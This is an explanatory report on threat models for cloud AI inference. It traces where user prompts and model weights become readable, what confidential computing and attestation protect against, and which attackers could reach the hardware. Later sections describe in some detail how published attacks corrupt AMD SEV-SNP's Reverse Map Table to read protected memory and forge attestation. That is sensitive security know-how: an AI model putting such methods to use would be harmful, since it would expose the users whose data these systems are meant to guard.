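# Threat models for hardware-level compromise of cloud AI inference

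## Where a prompt is readable in the cloud and what hardware protection promises

Cloud AI inference means running a trained AI model on servers that belong to someone other than the user. The user's device sends a prompt to a data centre, where the model computes a reply. The computation needs the actual content of the prompt, so at some point the prompt exists as readable plaintext on a machine that the user neither owns nor can inspect. Hardware-level compromise means observing or altering the computation through the chips, boards, memory, firmware or signing keys that the software relies on. Chip makers now sell processors designed to hide a running program from the rest of the server, and several AI companies have based privacy promises on them. How much protection these promises offer depends on who the attacker is and what the attacker can reach, which security engineers specify in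 a threat model.

Cloud inference involves three parties besides the user: the model provider, whose AI model answers the prompt; the operator, usually a cloud company, which runs the servers; and the vendor, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, which designs the processors and vouches for them. One company can fill several of these roles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to designing protected AI services, distinguishes two assets: the user's data, meaning prompts and outputs, and the model itself, chiefly its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them.

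Protecting either the model's weights or users' prompts does not automatically protect the other. A provider could use protected hardware to keep its weights from the cloud company and still run a program on that hardware that logs every prompt. The weights also stay in the machine for as long as the model is in service, while a prompt needs to be there only while the model answers it.

### The path on an ordinary server

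The user's device encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, using a key agreed with the machine at the other end of the connection. That machine rarely runs the model. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* (2025) describes a connection that ends at a Google Front End, which decrypts the traffic, chooses a server to handle it and encrypts it again using a key negotiated between Google's own services. Someone tapping the cable on either side of the front end gets ciphertext, but the prompt is in plaintext at the front end, where Google holds the keys.

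A company that rents Google's machines to host its own AI service has to check whether traffic is encrypted on the second leg, from the load balancer (the machine that spreads requests over many servers) to the backends. Automatic encryption covers only some kinds of load balancer, according to Google Cloud's *Encryption from the load balancer to the backends*. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 description of the company's own AI cloud, describes how engineers troubleshooting a load balancer that decrypts traffic may end up logging thousands of requests wholesale. Prompts also leak from gateways, monitoring systems, agent software and the inference program, according to Aziz and Shende (2025) in *Model-Side Confidential Inference Leveraging OpenSSL for End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference Pipelines*. Reading a prompt in any of these places doesn't require a hardware attack.

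The model server's CPU decrypts the request, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments a language model works on) and stores them in main memory. The hypervisor, the operator's software that creates and manages virtual machines, can read that memory. The tokens then cross PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, into the GPU's own memory. That memory also holds the weights and the KV cache, the GPU's stored intermediate results for the text so far. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the prompt, generated tokens, cache and weights as plaintext in host memory and on the interconnect, where the hypervisor, the host operating system or someone with physical access can read them.

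A large model runs on several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast link such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Google Cloud treats these links as separate from the networks whose encryption it describes. The reply returns the same way, in plaintext from GPU to CPU and then encrypted separately on each hop to the user.

### What the protection consists of

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to prevent the rest of the machine from reading or altering the code and data inside it. If a password-checking program runs in a TEE on a rented server, the server's administrator can still stop or delete the program, but should get nothing usable from reading its memory.

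Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and gave it little memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) puts a whole virtual machine inside the TEE, including the operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A company can move vLLM, a common program for serving language models, into a CVM mostly unchanged, whereas SGX would have required specially written software. CVMs also have more memory. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the step that turns text into tokens, puts the amount available at several terabytes.

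Memory encryption protects data when it leaves the CPU for main memory, which sits on separate chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each CVM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt all data written to the CVM's private memory and decrypt it when it is read back. An administrator who copies an ordinary server's memory can search the copy for a patient's name and find it. The same search of a CVM's memory should find only ciphertext, although the pattern of memory accesses stays visible, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out.

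Hiding a program is of little use if it is the wrong program. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the software loaded into a TEE. If somebody adds one line to the inference program to log prompts, the fingerprint changes completely. Remote attestation is a signed report from the hardware to a distant client, identifying the software and firmware it runs. A client program can compare the fingerprint in the report with the one the provider published, and send nothing if they differ.

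Attestation also protects the model's weights. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements against known-good values, after which the provider can release the key that decrypts the model. The check typically happens once, at startup, so it provides no evidence about what has happened to the machine since.

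The report also has gaps. On servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, the operator's software controls the switch that connects the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a customer could verify the CPU, the GPU's protected mode and the visible health of the link, but not the identity of that software or the routes it had programmed.

The root of trust is the key or component that every later check depends on and that is itself trusted without being checked. In a Blackwell GPU, it includes a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the silicon during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. Certificates from the vendor tie such a key to a genuine chip. Without them, Gloria Z notes, a client knows only that some key signed the hash. Anyone who copied the signing key could sign a report that makes any machine look uncompromised.

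The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a CVM with one GPU attached, it includes the CPU, the GPU and its firmware, the guest operating system, the GPU driver and the inference program. It excludes the hypervisor and the load balancer, so a bug in the driver can expose prompts, but a bug in the load balancer should not. Other designs set different boundaries. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also includes the host's software, because the company does not want to rely on the TEE alone.

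The inference program belongs on that list because it can send prompts out of the protected hardware even when that hardware works correctly. Gloria Z gives the example of a personal assistant bot whose owner runs it in an Amazon enclave and uses attestation to confirm that the code is exactly right. The bot calls Anthropic's Claude model over the internet, so every prompt leaves the enclave for servers outside it.

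### The same path through protected hardware

On a protected service, the client checks the attestation and then encrypts the prompt to a key that only the TEE holds. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat protocol in which the client and enclave agree on a temporary key, the enclave proves that it is a genuine NVIDIA H100 in its protected mode, and the two then exchange encrypted messages. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar design, in which the TEE generates its keys internally and the load balancer and network handle only ciphertext. This encryption prevents the front end, gateway and proxy from leaking the prompt, but the inference program can still leak it.

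The CPU decrypts the prompt inside the CVM and encrypts whatever it writes to main memory with the CVM's key, which the hypervisor cannot access. The GPU cannot access the CVM's private memory either, so the data has to pass through memory that both can use. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a shared session key at startup. The driver encrypts the data under keys from this session and places it in a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. A newer method encrypts the PCIe link directly and needs no bounce buffer, but both the CPU and GPU must support it. Some information about the traffic remains visible, because commands to the GPU have an encrypted payload but unencrypted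 queue metadata, as the talk accompanying *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports.

Other designs never give the CPU access to the decrypted prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The CPU forwards ciphertext it cannot decrypt, so it needs no TEE of its own.

Sources disagree about whether data stays encrypted once it is in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that prompts and weights do. Gu and colleagues, who analyzed how the H100's protected mode works, say that code and data must be plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to process them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing theft of weights, also describes plaintext protected by access control on both the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its successor Blackwell, because encrypting every access would be too slow. The plaintext account is much better supported.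 Asad and Grunseid measure performance and assume the security guarantee holds, and their own breakdown of what is encrypted lists transfers and commands but not GPU memory.

Timing tests also suggest that the B300 does not encrypt its GPU memory. Yin and Wang found that, with protection on, a B300 ran large matrix multiplications at 0.998 times its normal speed, while transfers from CPU to GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. A separate test of GPU memory slowed to 0.912 times normal speed, so the timings do not settle the matter alone. The RTX PRO 6000 is the one exception among Blackwell cards. Its memory is outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA's release notes list the traffic to it as encrypted.

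Whether the links between GPUs are encrypted depends on the GPU generation. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper servers give all eight GPUs to one CVM and leave NVLink unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected domain to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

| Stage | Ordinary server | CVM with a protected NVIDIA GPU |
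|---|---|---|
| Device to front end | Ciphertext; device and operator hold the key | Ciphertext; device and TEE hold the key |
| Front end, load balancer | Plaintext | Ciphertext; no key here |
| Network to the server | Usually ciphertext; operator holds the key | Ciphertext; device and TEE hold the key |
| Inside the CPU | Plaintext, within the hypervisor's reach | Plaintext, inside the CVM only |
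| Main memory | Plaintext | Ciphertext; CPU holds the key |
| CPU to GPU | Plaintext | Ciphertext; CVM and GPU hold the key |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Plaintext behind access control (H100, B200, B300) |
| GPU to GPU | Plaintext | Plaintext on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell |

On the way back, the GPU encrypts its output for the CVM, and the CVM encrypts the reply for the user's device.

This protection reduces speed by an amount that depends heavily on the software. On B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% in badly suited ones. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 13% to 27% on the B300 before their fixes, though most of their figures come from single runs. An operator who has not tuned the software therefore has a reason to leave the protection off.

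### Observing and tampering

An observer copies data without changing it. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the example of a PCIe bus analyser, common test equipment that sits between the CPU and the GPU and records the data passing between them. Maintenance features can also expose data, so in protected mode NVIDIA's GPUs disable their debugging port and performance counters and show the server's remote-management chip little more than the card's health.

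Tampering means changing the data, the code or the settings. When a model summarizes a medical record, an attacker who can only observe learns the diagnosis, while one who can tamper could also change a dose from 5 milligrams to 50. An attacker who cannot read a TEE's memory may try to get altered software running inside it to observe the data, which is why Gloria Z argues that privacy requires integrity.

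Encryption alone stops an attacker from reading a message, but not from flipping bits in it or recording it and sending it again later. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM on the link to the GPU to protect against these attacks too. Each message gets a fresh 96-bit number, the initialization vector, so the same text sent twice produces two different ciphertexts. Each message also carries a tag computed with the key, which the receiver checks to detect alterations. The receiver keeps its own count for the initialization vector instead of accepting the one sent with the message, so an old copy no longer decrypts. Main memory encryption on today's server CPUs lacks some of these safeguards.

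### A threat model for a hospital

A threat model has to state what is to be protected, from whom, what that attacker can get at, and which attacks are left out. Suppose a hospital wants a cloud model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. Its security officer might write:

- Asset: the text of the notes and letters, which must stay secret and arrive unaltered. The provider's weights are the provider's business.
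- Attacker: an employee of the cloud operator with administrator rights, or an intruder using that employee's password.
- Access: full control of the hypervisor, the host operating system and the data-centre network, but no chance to touch the machine.
- Exclusions: malware on the hospital's own computers, an operator who switches the service off, the time and length of each request, and flaws in the processors.

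This is short, but it is enough to reject some offers. A service that "encrypts data in transit and at rest" fails, because the administrator can read the notes in main memory while the model works on them. A CVM with an attested GPU is designed to protect against this attacker. The hospital would still want someone to examine the attested program, since a fingerprint only identifies the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise say that users who can't audit the workload have to trust the model's owner as well as the operator.

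Small changes to the written threat model can change what the hospital has to check. If the access line also allows a technician an hour alone with the server, the technician can reach the memory modules and PCIe slots, so the hospital has to ask what the vendor promises about attacks there. NVIDIA's threat model covers "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated" ones. If the hospital also worries about the model provider's staff, the software audit becomes its main defence rather than a precaution.

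### The contrast with end-to-end encryption

In a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone encrypts each message so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it. An attacker who controlled every server in between, down to the chips, could see that two people were exchanging messages but could not read them. Apple, which runs its iMessage service this way, explains that such designs can assure privacy because they prevent the service from computing on the data. A language model has to compute on the data, so Apple ruled out complete end-to-end encryption for its AI cloud.

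Both Apple and Cohere nevertheless describe encryption from the user's device to the TEE as end-to-end. That is a fair description of the network path. But one of the two ends is a server in a data centre that holds the plaintext and the keys, so an attacker who defeats that server's hardware gets the prompt, whereas the same attack on an iMessage server yields ciphertext.

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation allow computation on data that no single server can read. The first works directly on ciphertext, and the second splits the data among several machines. *OTRO* judges both too slow for interactive use, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider homomorphic encryption not yet mature enough for AI inference at scale. The remaining option is to run the model on one's own device, which keeps the prompt off other people's servers but limits the user to models small enough to fit.

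## Who could observe or tamper with the hardware

The hospital's security officer named one attacker, an administrator who works through software and never touches the machine. Others who could reach a prompt range from a customer renting space on the same server to a government that can recruit staff, intercept deliveries and issue legal orders. These attackers differ in what they can access, how much an attack would cost them, how likely someone is to notice it and how many users it would expose.

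### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, graded attackers by their resources in *Securing AI Model Weights*, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each grade, called an operational capacity (OC), describes the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the same five:

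- OC1: one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2: one capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Insiders also belong here. They have much less money and skill, but they already have access, and defending against them takes a comparable investment.
- OC4: about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year.
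- OC5: about 1,000 people, some years ahead of public research, with several years and up to $1 billion. Only a handful of top-priority state operations reach this level.

RAND built the scale around the theft of weights, which an attacker needs to copy only once and which no later repair can get back. A single prompt is usually worth far less, and few attackers would spend $10 million on one unless its author were a minister or a company planning a takeover. But an attacker who stays in place can keep collecting prompts as they arrive, so an operator who finds the attacker after a week instead of a year loses far fewer of them. Quick detection can't limit the damage in this way once the weights have been copied.

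Theft of prompts is also harder to detect than theft of model weights. RAND considers the size of frontier models, which runs to terabytes, an advantage for defenders because theft on that scale is easier to spot, whereas a million prompts of a thousand words each come to about 6 gigabytes.

Continuous exposure also lets an attacker with access to a small part of the hardware reach many people. Suppose a service spreads requests at random over 1,000 servers and an attacker can read one of them. The attacker sees at least one of a user's *k* requests with probability 1 − 0.999^*k*, which is about 10% after 100 requests and 95% after 3,000, roughly a year's use at eight a day. The attacker would still see only about one in a thousand of that user's prompts. If the service kept each conversation on one server, the attacker would reach fewer people but could read whole conversations.

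RAND notes that states maintain and reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them much less than developing the method did. A state that built a technique to steal weights or military secrets could later use it to collect prompts at little extra cost.

An attacker's budget is a poor guide to whether they can carry out a physical attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and undermines protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers. An OC1 attacker could afford the parts, and the design files are public, but they would lack a way into the building.

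### Nine attackers compared

Nobody publishes detection rates for these attackers. The entries on detection, cost and reach are judgements based on the access each attacker has.

| Attacker | Access | Possible gain | Cost | Chance of detection | Users within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Own programs on a shared server | Clues to a neighbour's activity; sometimes altered data | Server rental and specialist skill (OC2–OC3) | Low to moderate | Users of that server |
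| Remote intruder with administrator rights | Hypervisor, host system, network | Every prompt on an ordinary server; timing and access patterns from a CVM | $10,000 to $1 million (OC2–OC3) | Moderate, often late | Users of every server the stolen account controls |
| Cloud employee | The same, with valid credentials | The same | Little money; job and liberty at risk (OC3) | Moderate; logs can identify the person | Users of every server the employee manages |
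| Technician or contractor | Memory and PCIe slots, management ports | Data from a CVM, possibly signing keys, if also in control of the software | Hundreds of dollars in parts, plus a badge (OC3) | Moderate during the visit, lower afterwards | One server per device; far more if a signing key leaks |
| Operator as a company | Everything in the four rows above, plus the cameras and logs | Everything in the four rows above | Small in money, large in reputation | Low unless staff talk | All its customers |
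| Model provider | The program inside the TEE | Prompts in plaintext | Almost nothing | Low without a software audit | All users of its model |
| Supplier or shipper | Parts and firmware before installation | A lasting foothold | High, and hard to aim (OC3–OC4) | Low if the part works normally | Users of the altered servers |
| Chip vendor | Chip design, firmware, signing keys | False proof that a machine is genuine; weakened firmware | Small technically, ruinous if exposed | Low | All users of its chips, given a route to the data |
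| State | Any of the above, through recruitment, theft or law | Any of the above | Up to $1 billion, often much less (OC4–OC5) | Lowest | One chosen person or a whole service |

### Attackers who never touch the machine

A tenant has the least access. *Cascade* (2026), a paper on attacks that combine software and hardware flaws, assumes an attacker who runs programs on the same physical server as an AI service but has no administrator rights. The attacker can time accesses to shared caches to infer what other programs on the server are doing, or use Rowhammer, which accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the row next to it.

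This attacker may have trouble sharing hardware with a large model. NVIDIA assigns each GPU to one virtual machine at a time in its protected modes, and Cohere's *Security Model* describes dedicated servers for each customer of its protected service. The threat is more plausible for the smaller programs around a model, such as the gateway or a search tool, because an operator can more easily place them on shared machines.

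An intruder with a stolen administrator password has the same technical access as an employee with a valid one. On an ordinary server, either can read every prompt. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for protected clusters of servers, describes today's main safeguard as contractual, consisting of licences, compliance certificates and access rules that a sufficiently privileged insider can break. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) hides the plaintext from both attackers, but they can still look for clues in side channels such as timing and the pattern of memory accesses.

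The employee is the more plausible of the two for a grudge or a personal obsession, and the intruder for bulk collection. RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Several documented cases support them:

- An ADT home-security technician opened about 200 customers' accounts more than 9,600 times to watch their video feeds, and received a prison sentence of a little over four years, according to The Washington Times (2021). The same article reports US charges against two former Twitter employees for passing users' information to the Saudi government.
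- Google fired a site reliability engineer in 2010 for spying on teenagers through its services, as flyingpenguin's *Insider-threat as a Service (IaaS)* recounts. This blog post also quotes the security company Trend Micro on an employee who took names, email addresses and some telephone numbers from a customer-support database.
- In May 2026 a Virginia jury convicted one of two brothers on charges that included conspiracy to commit computer fraud. CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026) describes the deletion of US federal databases after an online hosting company dismissed the brothers.

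These cases show that people with trusted access abuse it, sometimes thousands of times before anyone stops them. They don't show how often this happens, because they include only people who were caught. They also involve accounts and databases rather than chips or memory modules, and none concerns AI prompts. Memory encryption would probably not have prevented most of them, because an application that displays customer data to staff decrypts it first. It helps against the smaller group of employees who could get a prompt only by reading it from a running server.

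### Attackers with a badge or a screwdriver

A technician has a legitimate reason to open a server. The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, often provides a second way in. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how technicians use it to get a virtual screen and keyboard, control the server's power and update firmware. The controller retains extensive control over the rest of the server even when the GPU is in protected mode.

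A DDRop attacker visits once to fit the interposer and then works in software, which requires control of the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine. A technician without that control would need an accomplice, so a lone, curious technician is a less likely attacker than the low price of the parts suggests. A more realistic threat is someone recruited by a criminal group or intelligence service for a single visit, since the recruiter can supply the interposer and the software.

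Public evidence for this kind of attack on cloud inference comes from laboratories. In their published responses to interposer attacks, Intel and AMD credit outside researchers and mention no use against a customer. It is not known how often anyone has tried one in a working data centre. RAND searched for real uses of the attack methods on its list and found them for the great majority, but it looked at digital systems in general rather than AI servers. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that states in particular have not tried these attacks, because many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

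The operator, as a company, can combine the technician's access with the administrator's, and it controls the cameras that would record them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from attacking its own servers. This is a reasonable argument that a provider is unlikely to have a secret policy of reading customers' prompts, since many employees would have to keep quiet about it. The argument is weaker for an attack that only two or three people know about, because the provider's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. Concern for reputation also offers little protection against an employee acting alone or a government order that the company is forbidden to disclose.

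### Attackers behind the software and the chip

The model provider can observe or tamper with inference most easily, because it needs no hardware attack. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a page in its guides to deploying protected AI, lists threats that a confidential virtual machine does not protect against, including a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, and an application that logs its users' data. Such logging is also the most plausible way for prompts to leak, because an engineer can cause it by accident by forgetting to turn off detailed logs.

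A supplier or shipper can tamper with the hardware before it is under the operator's guard, but may not know whose prompts a given server will process. The altered part also has to work normally, pass inspection and give the attacker some way to use it later. These constraints make tampering before delivery unattractive to ordinary criminals and more suitable for a state interested in one large buyer.

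A chip vendor holds the keys that make a machine look genuine but normally has no access to the cloud company's servers. To read a prompt, it would need either a partner who could redirect traffic to a fake machine or a firmware change that leaked data through a channel someone could monitor. The vendor has strong commercial reasons not to do either, so the more plausible danger is that someone steals its keys or forces it to cooperate.

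A state can use any of these people. The Twitter charges describe the simplest method, recruiting employees who already have access. A state is unlikely to target an ordinary user, although that user's prompts could still be collected in bulk. It is reasonable to assume that a state would target a diplomat or a defence contractor. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's judgement that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible". RAND was writing about weights, but an inference service also has to stay connected to the internet.

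RAND's experts agreed much more about what attackers at levels OC1 to OC3 could do than about the two highest levels, OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains and recruitment.

### What the chip vendors exclude

AMD's exclusions depend partly on whether the machine is running. According to 2021 slides by AMD's Brijesh Singh, SEV-SNP covers cold-boot attacks, in which someone recovers data from memory chips after cutting the power, but excludes attacks on the voltage or data buses of a running system. When researchers attacked the memory bus in 2025, AMD answered in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope.

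Intel (2025) took the same position on interposers. It said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that Intel says adds protection against one type of interposer attack. Beyond that, Intel advises customers to understand a platform's physical protections, which for cloud customers means relying on the operator.

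NVIDIA's position is less clear. The company aims to protect against basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones, and Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper counts interposers on the PCIe and DDR memory buses as basic. But the server's main DDR memory belongs to the CPU, and the white paper leaves its encryption to the CPU vendors. AMD and Intel both exclude interposers, so NVIDIA's goal depends partly on protection that neither company guarantees. *Trust & Threat Model*, however, excludes all physical attacks, as well as side channels.

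Excluding side channels has different consequences, because an attacker can exploit many of them without physical access to the hardware. AMD's *SNPeek*, its response to a toolkit for studying leaks from its CVMs, classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope, even though the attacker is the malicious hypervisor that CVMs exist to keep out. AMD has since added features to its Zen 5 processors that address some of these leaks. An administrator who cannot read a CVM's memory may therefore still learn something by observing it run, and the vendor would not consider that a breach of its security guarantees.

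There is a case for excluding physical attacks. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, consider it unlikely that vendors will cover them soon, because doing so would require new TEE designs. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article from autumn 2025, a veteran security specialist named Moore took the opposing view, calling physical access "the entire point". The same article reports that more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about TEEs. Customers can account for an exclusion stated in the vendor's documents only if the company selling them the service tells them about it.

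### The operator as both suspect and guard

Because of these exclusions, the chip vendor relies on the operator to keep attackers away from the machine, even though sellers of protected services tell users that they need not trust the operator. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such protection, acknowledge this. Their design trusts the cloud company as the physical host but not as the operator of the hypervisor, although the two are usually the same company. The trust in the physical host has no cryptographic basis. A customer who cannot trust Amazon's administrators with the prompt needs a separate reason to trust Amazon's technicians, such as locked cages, background checks or a rule that two people must be present.

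Other documents contain the contradiction without acknowledging it. Cohere's *Security Model* says that the cloud provider cannot read prompts, and it counts a privileged insider at that provider among the attackers its design addresses. It later lists "deep physical access", such as power analysis and invasive chip probing, as a remaining risk. An insider who fits an interposer in a few minutes is an attacker the design is meant to address, but the method is closer to those listed as a remaining risk. *EnclaveX* (2026), a research design for protected AI services, goes further and claims to withstand physical attacks such as memory probing. It runs on commercial TEEs, so that claim can be no stronger than the chip vendors' guarantees.

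How much this matters depends on where the server is. Hyperscale data centres, which the largest cloud companies run, restrict entry, vet their technicians and separate their management networks. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper on certifying private software, adds that their locations are often secret. It recommends against letting anyone with a motive to cheat host the machine, even if the host doesn't matter under the official threat model, and describes cloud companies as natural candidates for a neutral host.

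Now suppose the hospital finds a cheaper service that rents GPUs from whoever offers them. The owner of one server keeps it in a rented unit and is its administrator, technician and operator. Nobody else monitors physical access to the machine, so the owner can spend a month on an attack that a data-centre technician would have to complete in minutes. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for spreading inference over many such machines, therefore includes malicious operators among its adversaries and lists attestation, side channels and trust in the platform as remaining risks even for servers with TEEs.

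The hospital's software cannot tell these two hosts apart from an ordinary attestation report. Rezabek and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* that reports from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP contain no information about where the machine is. The server in the rented unit passes the same check as one in a cloud company's guarded data center, even though the server's owner has physical access to it, which the chip vendors' guarantees don't cover.

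## Attacks by whoever controls the server's software

AMD and Intel built their confidential virtual machines (CVMs) to keep out an attacker who runs the hypervisor but never opens the machine. The vendors' guarantee doesn't cover someone who fits an interposer, but a hypervisor that reads a CVM's memory does break it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published seven named attacks of this kind on AMD's SEV-SNP, and several gave the hypervisor access to everything in the CVM.

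The operator's administrators control the hypervisor as part of their job, and an intruder with one of their passwords controls it too. A tenant can sometimes gain some of the same access. Researchers read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from an ordinary guest machine through a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). The flaw affected AMD hosts that let customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. Such attacks are a good reason to use CVMs, because any CVM pages read this way should be ciphertext.

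Some of the attacks also require control of the BIOS (in its modern form, UEFI), the firmware that sets up the motherboard before the hypervisor starts. AMD promises protection even against an attacker who controls it. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes AMD's threat model as one in which the customer has to trust only the hardware, the processor's microcode, the firmware of AMD's security processor and the contents of the CVM. Fewer people can replace a server's BIOS than can log in to its hypervisor, but the operator as a company can, and so can staff who update firmware through the management controller.

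### The table that records who owns each page

Memory encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with a CVM's data, because the hypervisor still manages the memory. Even without the key, it could overwrite the data with garbage, swap two encrypted pages or replace a page with an older encrypted copy.

AMD's defence is the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has one entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry records the page's owner and what that owner may do with the page. Whenever any part of the system accesses main memory, the hardware checks the page's entry and blocks any access it does not allow. If page 5,000 belongs to the hospital's CVM, a hypervisor that tries to write to it gets an error.

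The table also protects a page of metadata about each CVM. Two items on that page are important because an attacker who can change either one does not have to break any encryption. The first is a flag that allows debugging. Developers use debug mode to inspect a CVM under test, and the owner of a CVM with real data turns it off. If an attacker can turn it back on, AMD's security processor will decrypt the CVM's memory on request. The second is the measurement, the fingerprint of the software that the CVM started with. If an attacker can change that, the processor signs a false report with a genuine key.

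A server with a terabyte of memory has about 268 million pages, so the table runs to gigabytes and has to sit in main memory with everything else. It therefore has to protect itself, using entries that cover its own pages and block the hypervisor from writing to them. This works only once those entries are correct. *RMPocalypse* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because something else must guard the table while it is being filled in.

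The Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor on the same chip, does that job. It runs firmware signed by AMD and is the root of trust for SEV-SNP. It fills in the table at start-up, creates and destroys CVMs, and signs their attestation reports.

### Corrupting the table at start-up

RMPocalypse, by Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich, exploits a mismatch between two protections. While the PSP sets up the table, a temporary barrier at the memory controller blocks writes from everything else. Once the table is ready, the barrier is removed and the table's own checks begin. But the checks apply when data enters the processor's cache (the small, fast memory close to the cores), while the barrier applies when data leaves the cache for main memory. A hypervisor can therefore place a write in the cache before the checks begin and send it to main memory after the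 barrier is removed, bypassing both.

One such 8-byte write to the entry that protects the table lets the hypervisor alter every other entry. Schlüter and Shinde turned on debug mode, forged attestation values, read and wrote a CVM's memory, and restored old copies of its registers, with a success rate of 100%. The flaw affected all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD released fixes in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025).

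The next attack, Fabricked, targets the same table in a different way and requires control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor. A modern AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory request to main memory or to a device such as a network card. Only the motherboard's maker knows which devices are on the board, so AMD lets the BIOS write many of the routing rules. The PSP checks the configuration before it enables SEV-SNP.

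Schlüter and colleagues found that the rules for main memory were properly locked against the BIOS but the rules for devices were not. The unlocked rules mattered, even though SEV-SNP keeps nothing important on devices, because the fabric applied them before the memory rules, contrary to AMD's documentation. A malicious BIOS could therefore send the PSP's writes to a device instead of the table. The table stayed partly blank even though the PSP reported a successful start-up. The attacker could then forge reports and read and write the CVM's memory.

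AMD fixed this flaw between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and disclosed it the following April in the bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). The bulletin's summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, though its list of fixes also covers the two older generations. It rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and counts a loss of integrity but none of confidentiality, even though the attack reads the victim's memory. This may be because the attacker corrupts the table first and reads the memory only as a consequence. An operator who schedules updates by severity score could easily postpone this one.

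Mior, a separate flaw in the same part of the system, became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes a routing change that sends the PSP's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a graphics card because the researchers believe the PSP reads back what it has written to check it, and the card's memory can return the expected values. Start-up finished without errors, but the entry that protects the real table was never set.

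The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, a modified BIOS and a PCIe device such as the graphics card. An AI server contains many PCIe devices, so the last requirement will stop few operators. In all 1,000 attempts, the team turned on debug mode in a CVM whose owner had disabled it, then read and wrote its memory. In a separate test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless CVM into a malicious one, and the malicious CVM's reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked on a system using ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even a CVM's encrypted memory.

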